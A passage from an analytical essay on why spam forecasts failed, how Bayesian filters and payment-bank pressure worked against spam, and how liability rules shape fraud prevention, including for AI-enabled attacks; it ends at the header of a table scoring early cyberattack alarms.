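Heckerman's condition came true. Microsoft later reported that spam made up 97 percent of all email, as Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. But the consequence Heckerman had said would follow did not. Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) found that 91 percent of American internet users used email in early 2007, the same share as in early 2003. The share of email users who said spam had made them use email less rose from 25 percent in 2003 to 29 percent in 2004, then fell to 22 percent in 2005 and 19 percent in 2007.

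Gates was also wrong. In the 2007 survey, 18 percent of users still called spam a big problem, and 37 percent said they were getting more of it in their personal accounts than a year earlier. In CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, Scott Chasin of the email security company MX Logic suggested that anyone who doubted this could log in and check.

Both forecasts failed because spam's share of the mail people saw stopped moving with its share of the mail sent. Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam* (2005) compared the two. MessageLabs, a filtering company, had measured a rise in spam from 40 percent of email in 2003 to 73 percent in 2004. Yet only 28 percent of people with a personal account said they were getting more spam than a year before, while 22 percent said they were getting less and 47 percent noticed no change.

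If 97 of every 100 messages are spam and a filter stops 99 percent of them, about one spam message gets through alongside the three good ones. Spam then makes up roughly a quarter of the inbox, compared with half of an unfiltered inbox in mid-2003. With a filter that stops 99.9 percent, the share drops to about 3 percent.

Providers also reported improvements. AOL said its members made 2.2 million spam complaints a day in November 2004, down from 11 million a year earlier. Seltzer (2005), in *Could We Actually Be Winning the Spam War?*, was skeptical because AOL was reportedly losing members, which would reduce complaints by itself, and because it also claimed that the amount of spam its filters blocked at the gateway had halved while everyone else was reporting an increase. He found Microsoft's claim more credible that its MSN customers were receiving over 60 percent less spam than a year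 earlier, mostly because of a new filter.

Gates was partly right about what MSN customers would see by his own deadline, but wrong about the reason. Securelist was about right on the reason, and its prediction that nearly all large mail services would have an effective filter by the end of 2004 was close. But it got the timing wrong, expecting spam to peak that year at 60 to 70 percent of mail and then recede, which did not happen. These figures date from the years when the forecasts came due, so they are a poor guide to how much spam reaches inboxes in 2026.

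### How a filter decides

Early filters used rules that people wrote by hand, such as a rule against the word "Viagra". The programmer Paul Graham helped to popularize a statistical method that needs no such rules. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, explained the simplest version. The user sorts old mail into spam and good mail, and the program counts how often each word turns up in each pile. If "cash" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 good ones, its spam probability is

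(200/1000) / (200/1000 + 3/500) = 0.971

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5, in either direction, and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

Graham's own filter treated any email with a spam probability above 0.9 as spam. The method is called Bayesian because it uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining evidence into a probability. Programmers call it naive because it counts every word as independent evidence, even though words like "click" and "here" often appear together.

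In an example shortened to two words, a message containing "cash" and another word with a spam probability of 0.9 scores 0.997. If the other word is the name of the reader's sister, with a probability of 0.01, the message scores only about 0.25 and gets through. Spammers would therefore benefit from including words that lower the score, but the most effective ones are the names of each reader's friends and colleagues, which spammers don't know. Odd spellings don't help for long either. "V1AGRA" hardly ever occurs in good mail, so once it has appeared in a few spam messages, the filter treats it as stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

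Graham said that his filter caught about 99.7 percent of his spam, but he was an expert who sorted his mail carefully. He acknowledged that the people who respond to a given piece of spam, perhaps 15 in a million, are probably the same people who would never bother to train a filter. As long as those few kept seeing spam, spammers would keep sending it to everyone. He urged AOL and Microsoft to ship filters already trained on mail that all their users had classified.

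Large email providers and filtering companies pooled information to identify spam. Hotmail had more than 100,000 volunteers a day label a message as spam or good, and it retrained its filter on their answers. Brightmail kept over a million decoy addresses that belonged to nobody, so any message that reached them had to be spam. It computed a short signature for each such message and sent updated lists to its corporate customers several times an hour. Brightmail claimed to stop 92 percent of spam this way, but MIT Technology Review reported that two of its big customers, Microsoft and EarthLink, put the figure nearer 70 percent.

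Filters can also block mail based on its sender. A blacklist records the internet addresses of computers that have sent spam, and a mail server can refuse anything from them. Spammers got around this in 2003 by sending through botnets, which are networks of other people's infected computers, and Securelist concluded, prematurely, that blacklists had become almost entirely useless. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reported that 81 percent of the 40,864 infected computers it observed in the Storm botnet appeared on a single widely used blacklist. Most of those were on the list before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and those added later were typically listed within an hour and a half.

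The original email protocol let senders write any return address they liked, so filters could not rely much on a sender's reputation. Two authentication standards addressed this. With DKIM, the sending domain attaches a digital signature, and with Sender ID, it publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Authentication keeps spammers from using the domain of a bank or a shop, so filters can safely let through mail that really comes from one. It does not show whether a message is spam. Spammers registered new domains and authenticated those, and at first they used Sender ID more than honest senders did.

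All of these methods work better for a provider with many mailboxes. One person's complaint can protect millions of others, and a company that handles a billion messages a day will notice a new campaign within minutes or hours. Kanich and colleagues tested this by adding their own accounts to Storm's mailing lists. Gmail let about 1 in 15,000 of the pharmacy spam messages addressed to those accounts into the inbox, Yahoo about 1 in 58,000 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department, on slightly looser settings than the default, let in about 1 in 760. They also found many small domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

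Kanich and colleagues warned against ranking the services on one short campaign. A big provider also has a disadvantage, since a spammer can open an account there and keep sending test messages until one gets through. Mailboxes weren't very concentrated in 2008 either. Hotmail, Yahoo and Gmail together accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses Storm was targeting. Still, the gap between 1 in 760 and 1 in 15,000 is large and in the expected direction.

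### What one message earns

The spammer's profit on a single message is

profit = d × c × m − s

where d is the delivery rate (the chance that the message reaches an inbox), c is the conversion rate (the chance that a message in the inbox leads to a sale), m is the spammer's margin on a sale, and s is the cost of sending the message.

Graham put the response rate at as little as 15 per million messages. He also quoted a spammer who charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses, or $88 per million. A customer of that spammer would need a margin of $88 / 15, or about $5.87 per response, to break even. If a filter then blocked 99 percent of the messages, responses would drop to 0.15 per million while the sending cost stayed the same. The break-even margin would rise a hundredfold to about $587 per response, which is more than almost anything sold through spam earns.

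Graham hoped that spammers would then give up. Paul Judge, who headed an internet research group on spam, expected them to send more instead. If a filter discards half of a batch, he told MIT Technology Review, the spammer will tend to send twice as much next time and look for cheaper ways to send it. Judge was right for the next few years, and the amount of spam kept rising even as filters improved. Sending more can't make a campaign profitable if it loses money on every message, but botnets had made s so small that many campaigns still earned a little.

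Nobody outside the business knew spam's real conversion rate until Kanich and colleagues measured it. The operators of the Storm botnet sent their orders through a layer of infected computers, which relayed them to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in some of the spam, so that anyone who clicked on an advertisement for pills reached a harmless copy of the pharmacy's site. Visitors could fill a shopping cart there but got an error message when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

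Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the relays passed on instructions to send 347.6 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 24 percent of them. The messages brought 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, about one for every 12.4 million messages. The shopping carts totaled $2,731.88, an average of just under $98.

| Case | Responses or sales per million messages | Sending cost per million | Margin per sale needed to break even |
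|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's figures, no filter | 15 | $88 | $5.87 |
| Graham's figures, filter blocks 99% | 0.15 | $88 | $587 |
| Storm's pharmacy campaign, at the market price of sending | 0.08 | About $80 | About $990 |

The Storm figure already includes the effect of every filter the messages met. But Graham counted responses, while Kanich and colleagues counted sales, so filters may not explain the drop from 15 to 0.08 per million. If a response only means a click, Storm did better than Graham's spammer, with about 30 visits per million.

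A spammer who advertised for an online pharmacy typically kept 40 to 50 percent of each sale, which came to at most $49 here. Anyone who rented a botnet at the usual price to send these messages would have needed $990 per sale to break even, and so would have lost heavily. The campaign went on anyway, and the researchers' explanation was that Storm's operators were advertising the pills themselves and paid nobody for delivery. The pharmacy messages went to the same mix of addresses as the messages that spread Storm, which only its operators would send. On a 50 percent commission, such a spammer earned about $3.90 per million messages and could make money only if sending cost less than that. If better filters had prevented another 99 percent of the sales, the limit would have been 4 cents per million.

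Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity, and that the whole pharmacy campaign would bring in roughly $3.5 million a year before anyone took a share. A security expert at IBM had claimed that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". If the pharmacy campaign was typical, which is far from certain, that claim was several hundred times too high. The estimate rests on 28 sales, and chance could easily have made that number 20 or 40. Kanich and colleagues strongly cautioned against using their conversion rates in any other context. But even if the true rate were several times higher, this campaign would still have made little per message and needed a nearly free way to send.

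The equation also explains why Gates liked the idea of charging senders. A fee of a tenth of a cent per message, which others were proposing at the time, would add $1,000 to the cost of a million messages, and Storm made less than $8 in sales per million. But the fee would have been hard to collect. Prince (2009), in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*, quoted an analyst who pointed out that nobody could track the spammers down because they were mailing through bots. The bill would have gone to the owners of the infected computers. Gates's computational puzzles had the same flaw, since a botnet's operator doesn't pay for the computing time either. Neither scheme is much use until most of the world's mail servers require it, so no provider had a good reason to go first, whereas a filter helps even the first provider that installs it.

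### Cutting off servers and banks

Filters work on d, but some defenders tried instead to raise s by taking away the spammers' equipment. In November 2008 internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets, and the volume of spam fell sharply. Losing the servers held spammers back only until they rented new ones, and by late January, according to Prince, spam was back to about 80 percent of its earlier volume.

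Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Spamalytics, then looked for something that spammers would find harder to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), they collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam in 2010, followed them to the shops that sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and bought some of the products. One email with the subject "VIAGRA Official Site" led to a Russian web address, a name server in China and a website in Brazil. A computer in Turkey took the card details, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

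Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) noted that goods arrived after almost every purchase that went through. The shops advertised by spam had a practical reason to deliver, because a customer who gets nothing asks the card company for a refund, and a shop with too many refunds can lose the merchant account it needs to accept cards.

The scarce resource for spammers was the merchant account, which they needed to take card payments. They could buy a new web address for under a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies. But they depended on Visa and Mastercard to reach Western customers, and few banks would knowingly handle such sales. Three banks processed the payments for more than 95 percent of the goods that the spam advertised. A shop that lost its account had to pass days or weeks of checks with a new bank and a payment processor. It could also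 lose money it had already earned, because banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months.

In 2011 the researchers could only guess what would happen if someone attacked the shops' merchant accounts, but they could soon measure it. Visa tightened its rules that June, and companies whose products the shops were copying began to file complaints about individual accounts. For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales networks over about two years, and worked with card issuers to identify which bank took the money each time.

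The effect depended on how persistent the complaints were. In November 2011 a major software maker began a systematic campaign against the accounts of shops selling pirated software. The sellers' usual banks dropped out, the sellers spread across eleven new ones, and many of the orders the researchers placed after that failed. McCoy and colleagues describe the result as the "decimation" of credit card sales of pirated software. One of the sellers' main banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, collapsed in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time, so the complaints were not the only cause. They were probably the main one, because a single bank failure would not have kept the sellers from settling at another bank.

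Online pharmacies faced less careful pressure and coped better. Some closed or turned to riskier payment methods. But when six of the larger networks left a bank in Baku in February 2011, they all moved to another bank in the same city, and later that year to a third. So spammers can replace a bank if nobody complains about the new one. When someone did complain, the account generally went out of use within a month, Krebs on Security reported.

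This pressure hurt the sellers because their profit margins were small. A cost breakdown in slides by Savage (2013), who worked on all three studies, puts profit at 16.3 percent. The sellers responded by making it harder to identify their banks. Investigators have to buy something from a shop to find out which bank handles its payments. By 2016, the criminals' payment processors were screening out suspected test purchases and sharing blacklists of the people who made them, according to a talk by McCoy (2016).

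Virus Bulletin had warned that closing three banks would not end spam. The warning was sensible, because plenty of spam doesn't sell anything by credit card. Pressure on the banks also can't be what kept email usable, because email use was already holding steady in the Pew surveys by 2007, four years before anyone put serious pressure on the merchant accounts. Filters made spam tolerable, and the pressure on banks later made one kind of spam less profitable.

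The warnings of 2003 may have helped a little by drawing attention to spam, but providers hardly needed them. They were already paying to carry billions of unwanted messages a day and hearing from angry customers. Graham thought the sudden rush of new filters came simply because spam had become bad enough for people to take it seriously. If so, the forecast was much less self-defeating than it looks, because the harm itself prompted the response while spam was still only a nuisance. Other attacks may do their worst damage before anyone has time to react.

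### What the filters cost

Every filter loses some good mail. In 2003 a typical rule-based filter discarded about 1 legitimate message in 1,000 and a Bayesian one about 1 in 2,000, while Brightmail, which let through much more spam, lost about 1 in a million. Someone who receives 20 real messages a day would lose about seven a year to a rule-based filter, and one of those could be a job offer. Seltzer's sister turned off AOL's filter for most of 2004 because she found that it lost too much good mail. Many people would never know what they had missed. In the 2007 Pew survey, 46 percent of users said they checked their spam folder almost never or not at all.

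Blacklists could fail on a larger scale. Securelist described how one, Osirusoft, ended up listing the entire world in 2003 after attackers flooded it with traffic. Mail servers that relied on the list rejected everything, and their users lost two days of mail. Other blacklists sometimes blocked all email from China or South Korea because so much spam came from there.

These mistakes matter more when a few companies make most of the decisions. Fallows predicted in 2003 that defeating spam would make email "more regulated, more monitored, more closed-door", and this has held up better than anything Swindle or Gates said. Anyone can still set up a mail server, but its mail now has to pass the filters of a handful of large providers, and its owner has little recourse if one of them flags the server as suspicious. Apple and Google have similar control over phone software, though email reached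 this point without being redesigned.

Trust in email didn't recover either. In 2003, 52 percent of users said spam had made them less trusting of email, and in 2007, 55 percent did. Phishing may be part of the reason. Between 2005 and 2007, the share of users who reported receiving phishing emails barely changed, from 35 to 36 percent, while the share who reported receiving pornographic spam fell from 63 to 52 percent.

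The profit equation may explain why phishing lasts. A stolen bank login can be worth far more than a $49 commission on pills, so a thief can profit at a much lower delivery rate. The thief also doesn't need a merchant account, which avoids the pressure that hurt the software sellers, but still needs some other way to cash out.

A higher margin also lets a thief put more work into each message. A message written to one person by name, about something that person is expecting, gives the filter little evidence, because no decoy address receives a copy and no other user has reported the same text. Labor limits this kind of attack. If each message takes $5 worth of time to research and write, and one in a hundred succeeds, the thief needs to make $500 per success to break even. That rules out most private individuals as targets, but not a company's accounts department. An AI model that did the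 same work for 5 cents would lower the figure to $5.

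## Did liability rules keep attacks down, and do they reach AI-enabled attacks?

A thief who has stolen a bank login still needs to get money out of the account, and the bank can make that harder. The bank's effort to do so depends partly on liability rules, which determine who bears the loss after an attack. Economists who study security argue that the loss should fall on whoever can best prevent it, because that party will then pay for prevention.

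A company gains from buying a defense if

s × r × L > C

where L is the yearly loss from an attack, r the fraction of that loss the defense would prevent, s the share of the loss that the company itself bears, and C the yearly cost of the defense. Suppose fraudsters take £10 million a year from a bank's customers, and a monitoring system costing £1.5 million would stop 40 percent of it. A bank that refunds every victim saves £4 million and buys the system. A bank that refunds only a quarter of the losses saves itself £1 million and doesn't. Its customers would have saved the other £3 million, but they can't install a monitoring system at the bank.

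If the company has no defense that works, r is close to zero, and making it pay only moves the loss.

### Phantom withdrawals

The classic comparison is between how American and British banks handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson described an American case in which a customer denied making a withdrawal and the court believed her over the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud. British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

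The American rule invited some false claims, which cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. Anderson also credited it with encouraging banks to adopt encryption and video cameras. In Britain, branch staff turned complaints away, so the banks had no central record to search for patterns of fraud, and dishonest employees knew they were unlikely to be caught. Employees who stole cards tended to use them near the victim's home, and the banks took this as evidence that customers were careless.

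In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash machine transactions, or 1 in 1.5 million. That estimate rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times higher, while hundreds of customers were suing the banks. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, which would give someone who used a machine every week for 50 years about a one in four chance of a problem.

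This is good evidence that liability affects how much a bank learns about its own failures. It is weaker evidence that liability affects fraud, because Anderson gave no fraud rate for either country and was advising the customers in the lawsuit. American banks also had gaps in their security. At least 1,000 American centers processed their own card transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 had bought the secure devices that keep programmers from seeing PINs. And in many countries organized crime ignored cash machines for years, so losses could stay low regardless of who was liable.

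Anderson went further in *Liability and Computer Security*, arguing that many security systems serve at least as much to shed liability as to reduce risk. In 2000 the security consultant Brian Gladman and co-authors raised the same concern about online banking, warning that some British banks were adopting terms that could make customers liable for transactions they had never authorized.

### Chip cards in American shops

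American law limits how much a bank customer can lose to unauthorized transfers. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing it's gone loses at most $50, and one who reports later loses at most $500. Losses can be unlimited only for transfers made after the customer has failed for 60 days to report a fraudulent charge on a statement. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card, according to official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

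That left banks and shops to divide most of the loss. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card paid for counterfeit fraud. The card networks then changed their rules so that the shop paid if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read it. A chip creates a new code for each payment, which makes it far harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found that chip payments rose from under 5 percent of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022.

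The rule clearly led shops to buy terminals, but it had much less effect on fraud. On the large networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit debit card fraud cost 9.0 cents per $100 spent in person in 2015, 6.6 cents in 2017 and 9.1 cents in 2021. It cost 8.0 cents in 2023 (Hayashi 2026, *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*). In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud on all cards cost around 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

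Hayashi suspects that card skimming is part of the explanation. Thieves copy the magnetic stripe that American cards still carry, and some terminals accept the stripe when they can't read the chip. The large American networks also didn't require a PIN with the chip, and fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on those networks rose from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100 between 2015 and 2021. The new rule made shops pay if they lacked a chip terminal, but terminals alone weren't enough to stop the fraud.

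Much of the loss moved to merchants. A Kansas City Fed study found that their loss rate on in-person signature payments rose sixfold after the change. Merchants bore 49.9 percent of all debit card fraud losses in 2023, up from 38.3 percent in 2011, according to PPC Land. Cardholders are also paying more despite the legal limits, and by 2023 they bore nearly a quarter of in-person debit fraud losses on the large networks. The rules protecting them did not change between 2011 and 2021, and Hayashi could not establish why their losses were growing.

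### Fraud that moves elsewhere

When a rule does make one kind of fraud harder, thieves may switch to another. The Federal Reserve (2018) reported that in-person card fraud in the United States fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, grew from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Thieves seem to have moved from shops to websites and stolen more there.

But online spending was growing as well. The Kansas City Fed found that the rate of online debit card fraud rose faster in the two years before the chip rule than in the two years after. In many other countries, online fraud rose sharply when they adopted chips. The United States may have differed because fraud in shops was still fairly easy, so thieves had less need to move online. Debit cards may not be typical, though, since the Federal Reserve found that the online fraud rate for all cards did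 rise significantly in 2016.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers a longer period. It shows that counterfeit card losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, while remote purchase fraud losses fell only slightly, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. Thieves may have moved online earlier, when Britain first adopted chips, but since 2016 total card fraud has fallen relative to spending, from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent.

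### When the victim makes the payment

Refund rules traditionally covered only payments the customer had not authorized. In authorized push payment fraud, a criminal persuades the victim to make the transfer, for example by posing as a bank employee or selling a fake investment. Some British payment firms refunded victims under a voluntary code, but the firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

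Since October 2024 the UK has required payment firms to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after some in the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The receiving firm's share, s, rose from about zero to one half.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimated that losses in the rule's first year were about 21 percent, or £73 million, lower than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, and so had the strongest new incentive, cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 percent at most. One firm's chief executive led a review of its defenses because of the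 new exposure, and the firm then added detection models and a way to hold risky payments. The industry spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on such measures and on handling claims, which was less than the reduction in losses.

Still, the firms with the worst records might have improved without the rule, because they had the most room to improve. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Losses were already falling before the rule took effect. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) shows they were 18 percent lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Firms had known the final terms since December 2023 and may have reduced losses by preparing early, but the decline could also have had another cause.

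Most of the difference between the evaluation and the banks' own figures, which show losses from this kind of fraud rising 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million, comes from dates, as UK Finance (2026) explained in its response. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 probably began before the rule. Investment scams were the largest category in UK Finance's figures, at £221.5 million, but Frontier Economics' main estimate includes only scams reported within six months, so it provides little evidence about them. The rule probably reduced scams that victims notice quickly, but its effect on those that take longer to notice is not yet known.

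Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international payments, which are exempt, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that increase came from criminals avoiding the rule, it would cancel more than half of the £73 million, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been rising since early 2023, and most of them are already in the data behind the £73 million estimate.

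The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign in the rule's first 18 months that refunds make customers careless, a common objection to them. Victims got back 88 percent of eligible losses, and firms rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care. But only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so this is a weak test of the objection.

The results also depended on which scams banks could prevent. Before a transfer, British banks can check whether the name the customer entered matches the name on the receiving account. This helps when a criminal poses as the customer's lawyer or bank, and the share of authorized payment fraud losses from scams of that type fell from over half in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. The check helps much less when the victim does intend to pay the criminal, as in investment, romance and purchase scams. Losses from each of those reached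 a record in 2025.

UK Finance, which represents the companies that currently pay, says reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud" and wants technology and phone companies to pay as well. Its argument is sound despite that interest. About two-thirds of the cases in 2025 began online, although City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reported that these cases accounted for only a little over 30 percent of losses. When one large platform tried screening advertisements with the banks' intelligence, it detected 30 percent more fraudulent advertisements. Platforms can prevent some of this fraud, but the refund rule gives them no reason to. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to start a formal consultation on its rules in December 2026.

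### Software makers

Liability has played a much smaller part in the rest of computer security. Software licenses have long disclaimed responsibility for security flaws, and American courts have generally been reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The White House's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress had not passed such a law when the Biden administration left office.

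So liability can't be the general explanation for why intrusions stayed limited where they did. Apple restricted what could run on an iPhone, and email providers built spam filters, for commercial reasons, though neither faced damages if they failed. Attacks can hurt a company that isn't liable for them, because its customers complain or leave and its servers fill with junk. Liability matters most where a company can leave the loss with its customers and hardly suffer, as the British banks did in 1992.

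Even so, software companies might well have shipped fewer flaws if they had been liable for the damage, though they might also have charged more or released less. There is no good comparison, because no large country made software companies pay for intrusions the way American banks paid for disputed withdrawals.

The European Union is moving in that direction with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers most software and connected devices sold there. From September 11, 2026, manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The requirement to design products securely doesn't apply until December 11, 2027. Manufacturers that break the rules risk large fines, but the fines don't go to the victims.

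The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of software, including AI systems, liable to compensate people harmed by a defect, even without negligence. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, though each member state has to write it into national law, and some may be late. Weak security can count as a defect, and the manufacturer is still liable if a hacker exploited it. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property, or the loss of data they did not use for work. This excludes most of the financial harm from cybercrime, such as money stolen from bank accounts and business that companies lose after ransomware attacks.

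### Can a victim sue the developer of an AI model?

The case is harder when a criminal uses an AI model to attack somebody else, because the model may have written exactly the program the user asked for and so have no defect in the ordinary sense. Courts have not yet decided how the revised directive applies, because it doesn't cover any product yet.

Governments have considered more direct rules but mostly haven't adopted them. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault caused harm, then announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers of the largest models over catastrophic harm, including harm from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53, a narrower California law passed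 in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives victims of an attack no new claim for damages.

Without a special rule, a victim would rely mainly on ordinary negligence law. The victim would need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure contributed to the attack, and that the developer should be liable for a crime someone else chose to commit. The second point depends on uplift, meaning how much more the attacker could do with the model than without it. If another model would have worked just as well, a court may find that the developer's failure made no difference.

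### Which AI-enabled attacks the rules reach

The payment rules give banks a reason to prevent AI-enabled fraud, even though they don't mention AI. A British bank owes the same refund whether a person or a model wrote the messages that fooled its customer. The incentive also grows with the threat. In the earlier example, the bank that bore only a quarter of the losses had no reason to buy the monitoring system. If AI pushed total losses above £15 million a year, the system would save even that bank more than it cost.

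Some evidence suggests that scam attempts are rising but defenses are stopping much of the increase. BioCatch, a fraud detection company that contributed a foreword to UK Finance's report, counted 62 percent more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while successful cases of authorized payment fraud across the industry rose only 7 percent. However, BioCatch sells such defenses, and better detection can itself raise the number of recorded attempts. UK Finance has blamed AI for making fraud easier to commit. But voice cloning should be most useful for impersonation, and losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff were at their lowest since 2020.

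Even for payments, the protection is uneven. The British rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so a large company tricked into paying someone posing as an executive bears its own loss. The company can also prevent such payments by requiring a second person to approve them, which makes this gap less serious. In the United States, the $50 and $500 limits apply to unauthorized transfers, and people who were tricked into sending money themselves often have no right to a refund. Those limits have traditionally not covered wire transfers. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026), a federal appeals court was still considering in May 2026 whether they should cover some wire transfers that consumers start online.

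These rules mostly don't cover extortion. A ransomware victim typically pays in cryptocurrency, and no bank has to refund the ransom. An attack can stop a hospital from treating patients, which gives it a strong reason to protect itself, but it can't fix a flaw in another company's software, and that company still bears little of the hospital's loss. The rules apply even less to espionage. A government that steals documents doesn't need to turn them into cash, the victim may never learn of the theft, and victims who do can rarely collect damages from a foreign state.

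Liability could influence a developer's decision to release another open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It would not affect copies already on attackers' computers, which the developer cannot monitor or recall. The revised EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

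## What became of the warnings about fast worms and a digital Pearl Harbor?

Liability rules and the need to cash out restrain thieves, but they do little to restrain vandals or governments at war, and the gravest forecasts were about attackers like these. According to Rivero in *Stop waiting for a "cyber Pearl Harbor"*, people have predicted a deadly cyberattack since at least 1991. By 2002, researchers were also warning of worms that could overrun the internet before anyone had time to react.

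### Six alarms

IBM researchers were tracking viruses on several hundred thousand office PCs in 1992, and their records give further reason to doubt that publicity averted a Michelangelo disaster. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) report in *Computer Viruses* that so many people checked their machines before March 6 that virus reports reached a record. But they mostly found other viruses, and one called Stoned turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. IBM had estimated that about as many hard disks would fail by chance that day as the virus would wipe. The sample came mostly from large companies that managed viruses centrally, so homes may have fared worse. Rosenberger's timeline in *Michelangelo fiasco* (1992) records that a Hamburg professor had put the infection rate in the United States at 25 percent, and that AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs.

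In 1993, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND published an article titled "Cyberwar Is Coming!" Later writers often treat it as the start of the alarm. RUSI's *AI and Cyber*, for example, traces the fear of a "war in the wires" back to it. But when Arquilla and Ronfeldt restated the idea in *Cyberwar and Netwar* (1995), they used "cyberwar" to mean military operations organized around information, and did not forecast a crippling attack on banks or power grids. Their model was the Mongol cavalry, who were usually outnumbered but knew where the enemy was. They expected small, mobile forces with better information to defeat large, dug-in armies, and thought cyberwar might be to the 21st century what blitzkrieg was to the 20th. Armies do depend much more on information now. In Ukraine, though, drones and satellites have made it hard for either side to move unseen, and large armies have dug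 in and fought a war of attrition.

After September 11, 2001, many officials and experts expected terrorists to launch cyberattacks. In June 2002 *The Washington Post* reported fears that al-Qaeda was close to using the internet to cause bloodshed. Ten years later Panetta, the US defense secretary, still listed extremist groups among the possible attackers. Terrorists used the internet constantly for propaganda and recruitment, but their known attacks were modest. In 2015, for example, a hacker gave the Islamic State the stolen personal details of about 1,300 American military and government staff, which put them at risk.

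Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected several million Windows computers. Analysts found that on April 1, 2009, it would start checking a much longer list of web addresses for new instructions, and some news reports suggested that those instructions might cripple the internet. The day passed quietly, perhaps partly because security companies and the registries that manage web addresses had worked together to block many of the addresses. About a week later, Conficker's operators used another channel to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some of the machines. They apparently wanted to make money from their botnet, which required a working internet.

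The best-known warning came from Defense Secretary Leon Panetta in October 2012. According to the transcript in Lawfare's *SecDef Panetta Speech on Cybersecurity*, he told business leaders in New York that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across much of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be "a cyber Pearl Harbor". He gave no date or probability. The most destructive case he could cite was Shamoon, a virus that had just ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* objected that even the newly declassified parts of the speech were already public.

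Panetta wanted Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill. Rivero reports that he later called the Pearl Harbor language "a club across the head" for people who won't pay attention. The bill failed, so the warning did not help prevent an attack by getting the law passed, as he had hoped. He also told Adam Stone, for *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command*, that he was partly trying to show support for the military's new cyber force. The speech probably had more effect on that goal than on the bill.

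The table scores these five alarms and the 2002 forecast of fast worms, which needs a longer account.

| Alarm | Direction | Date | Size | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
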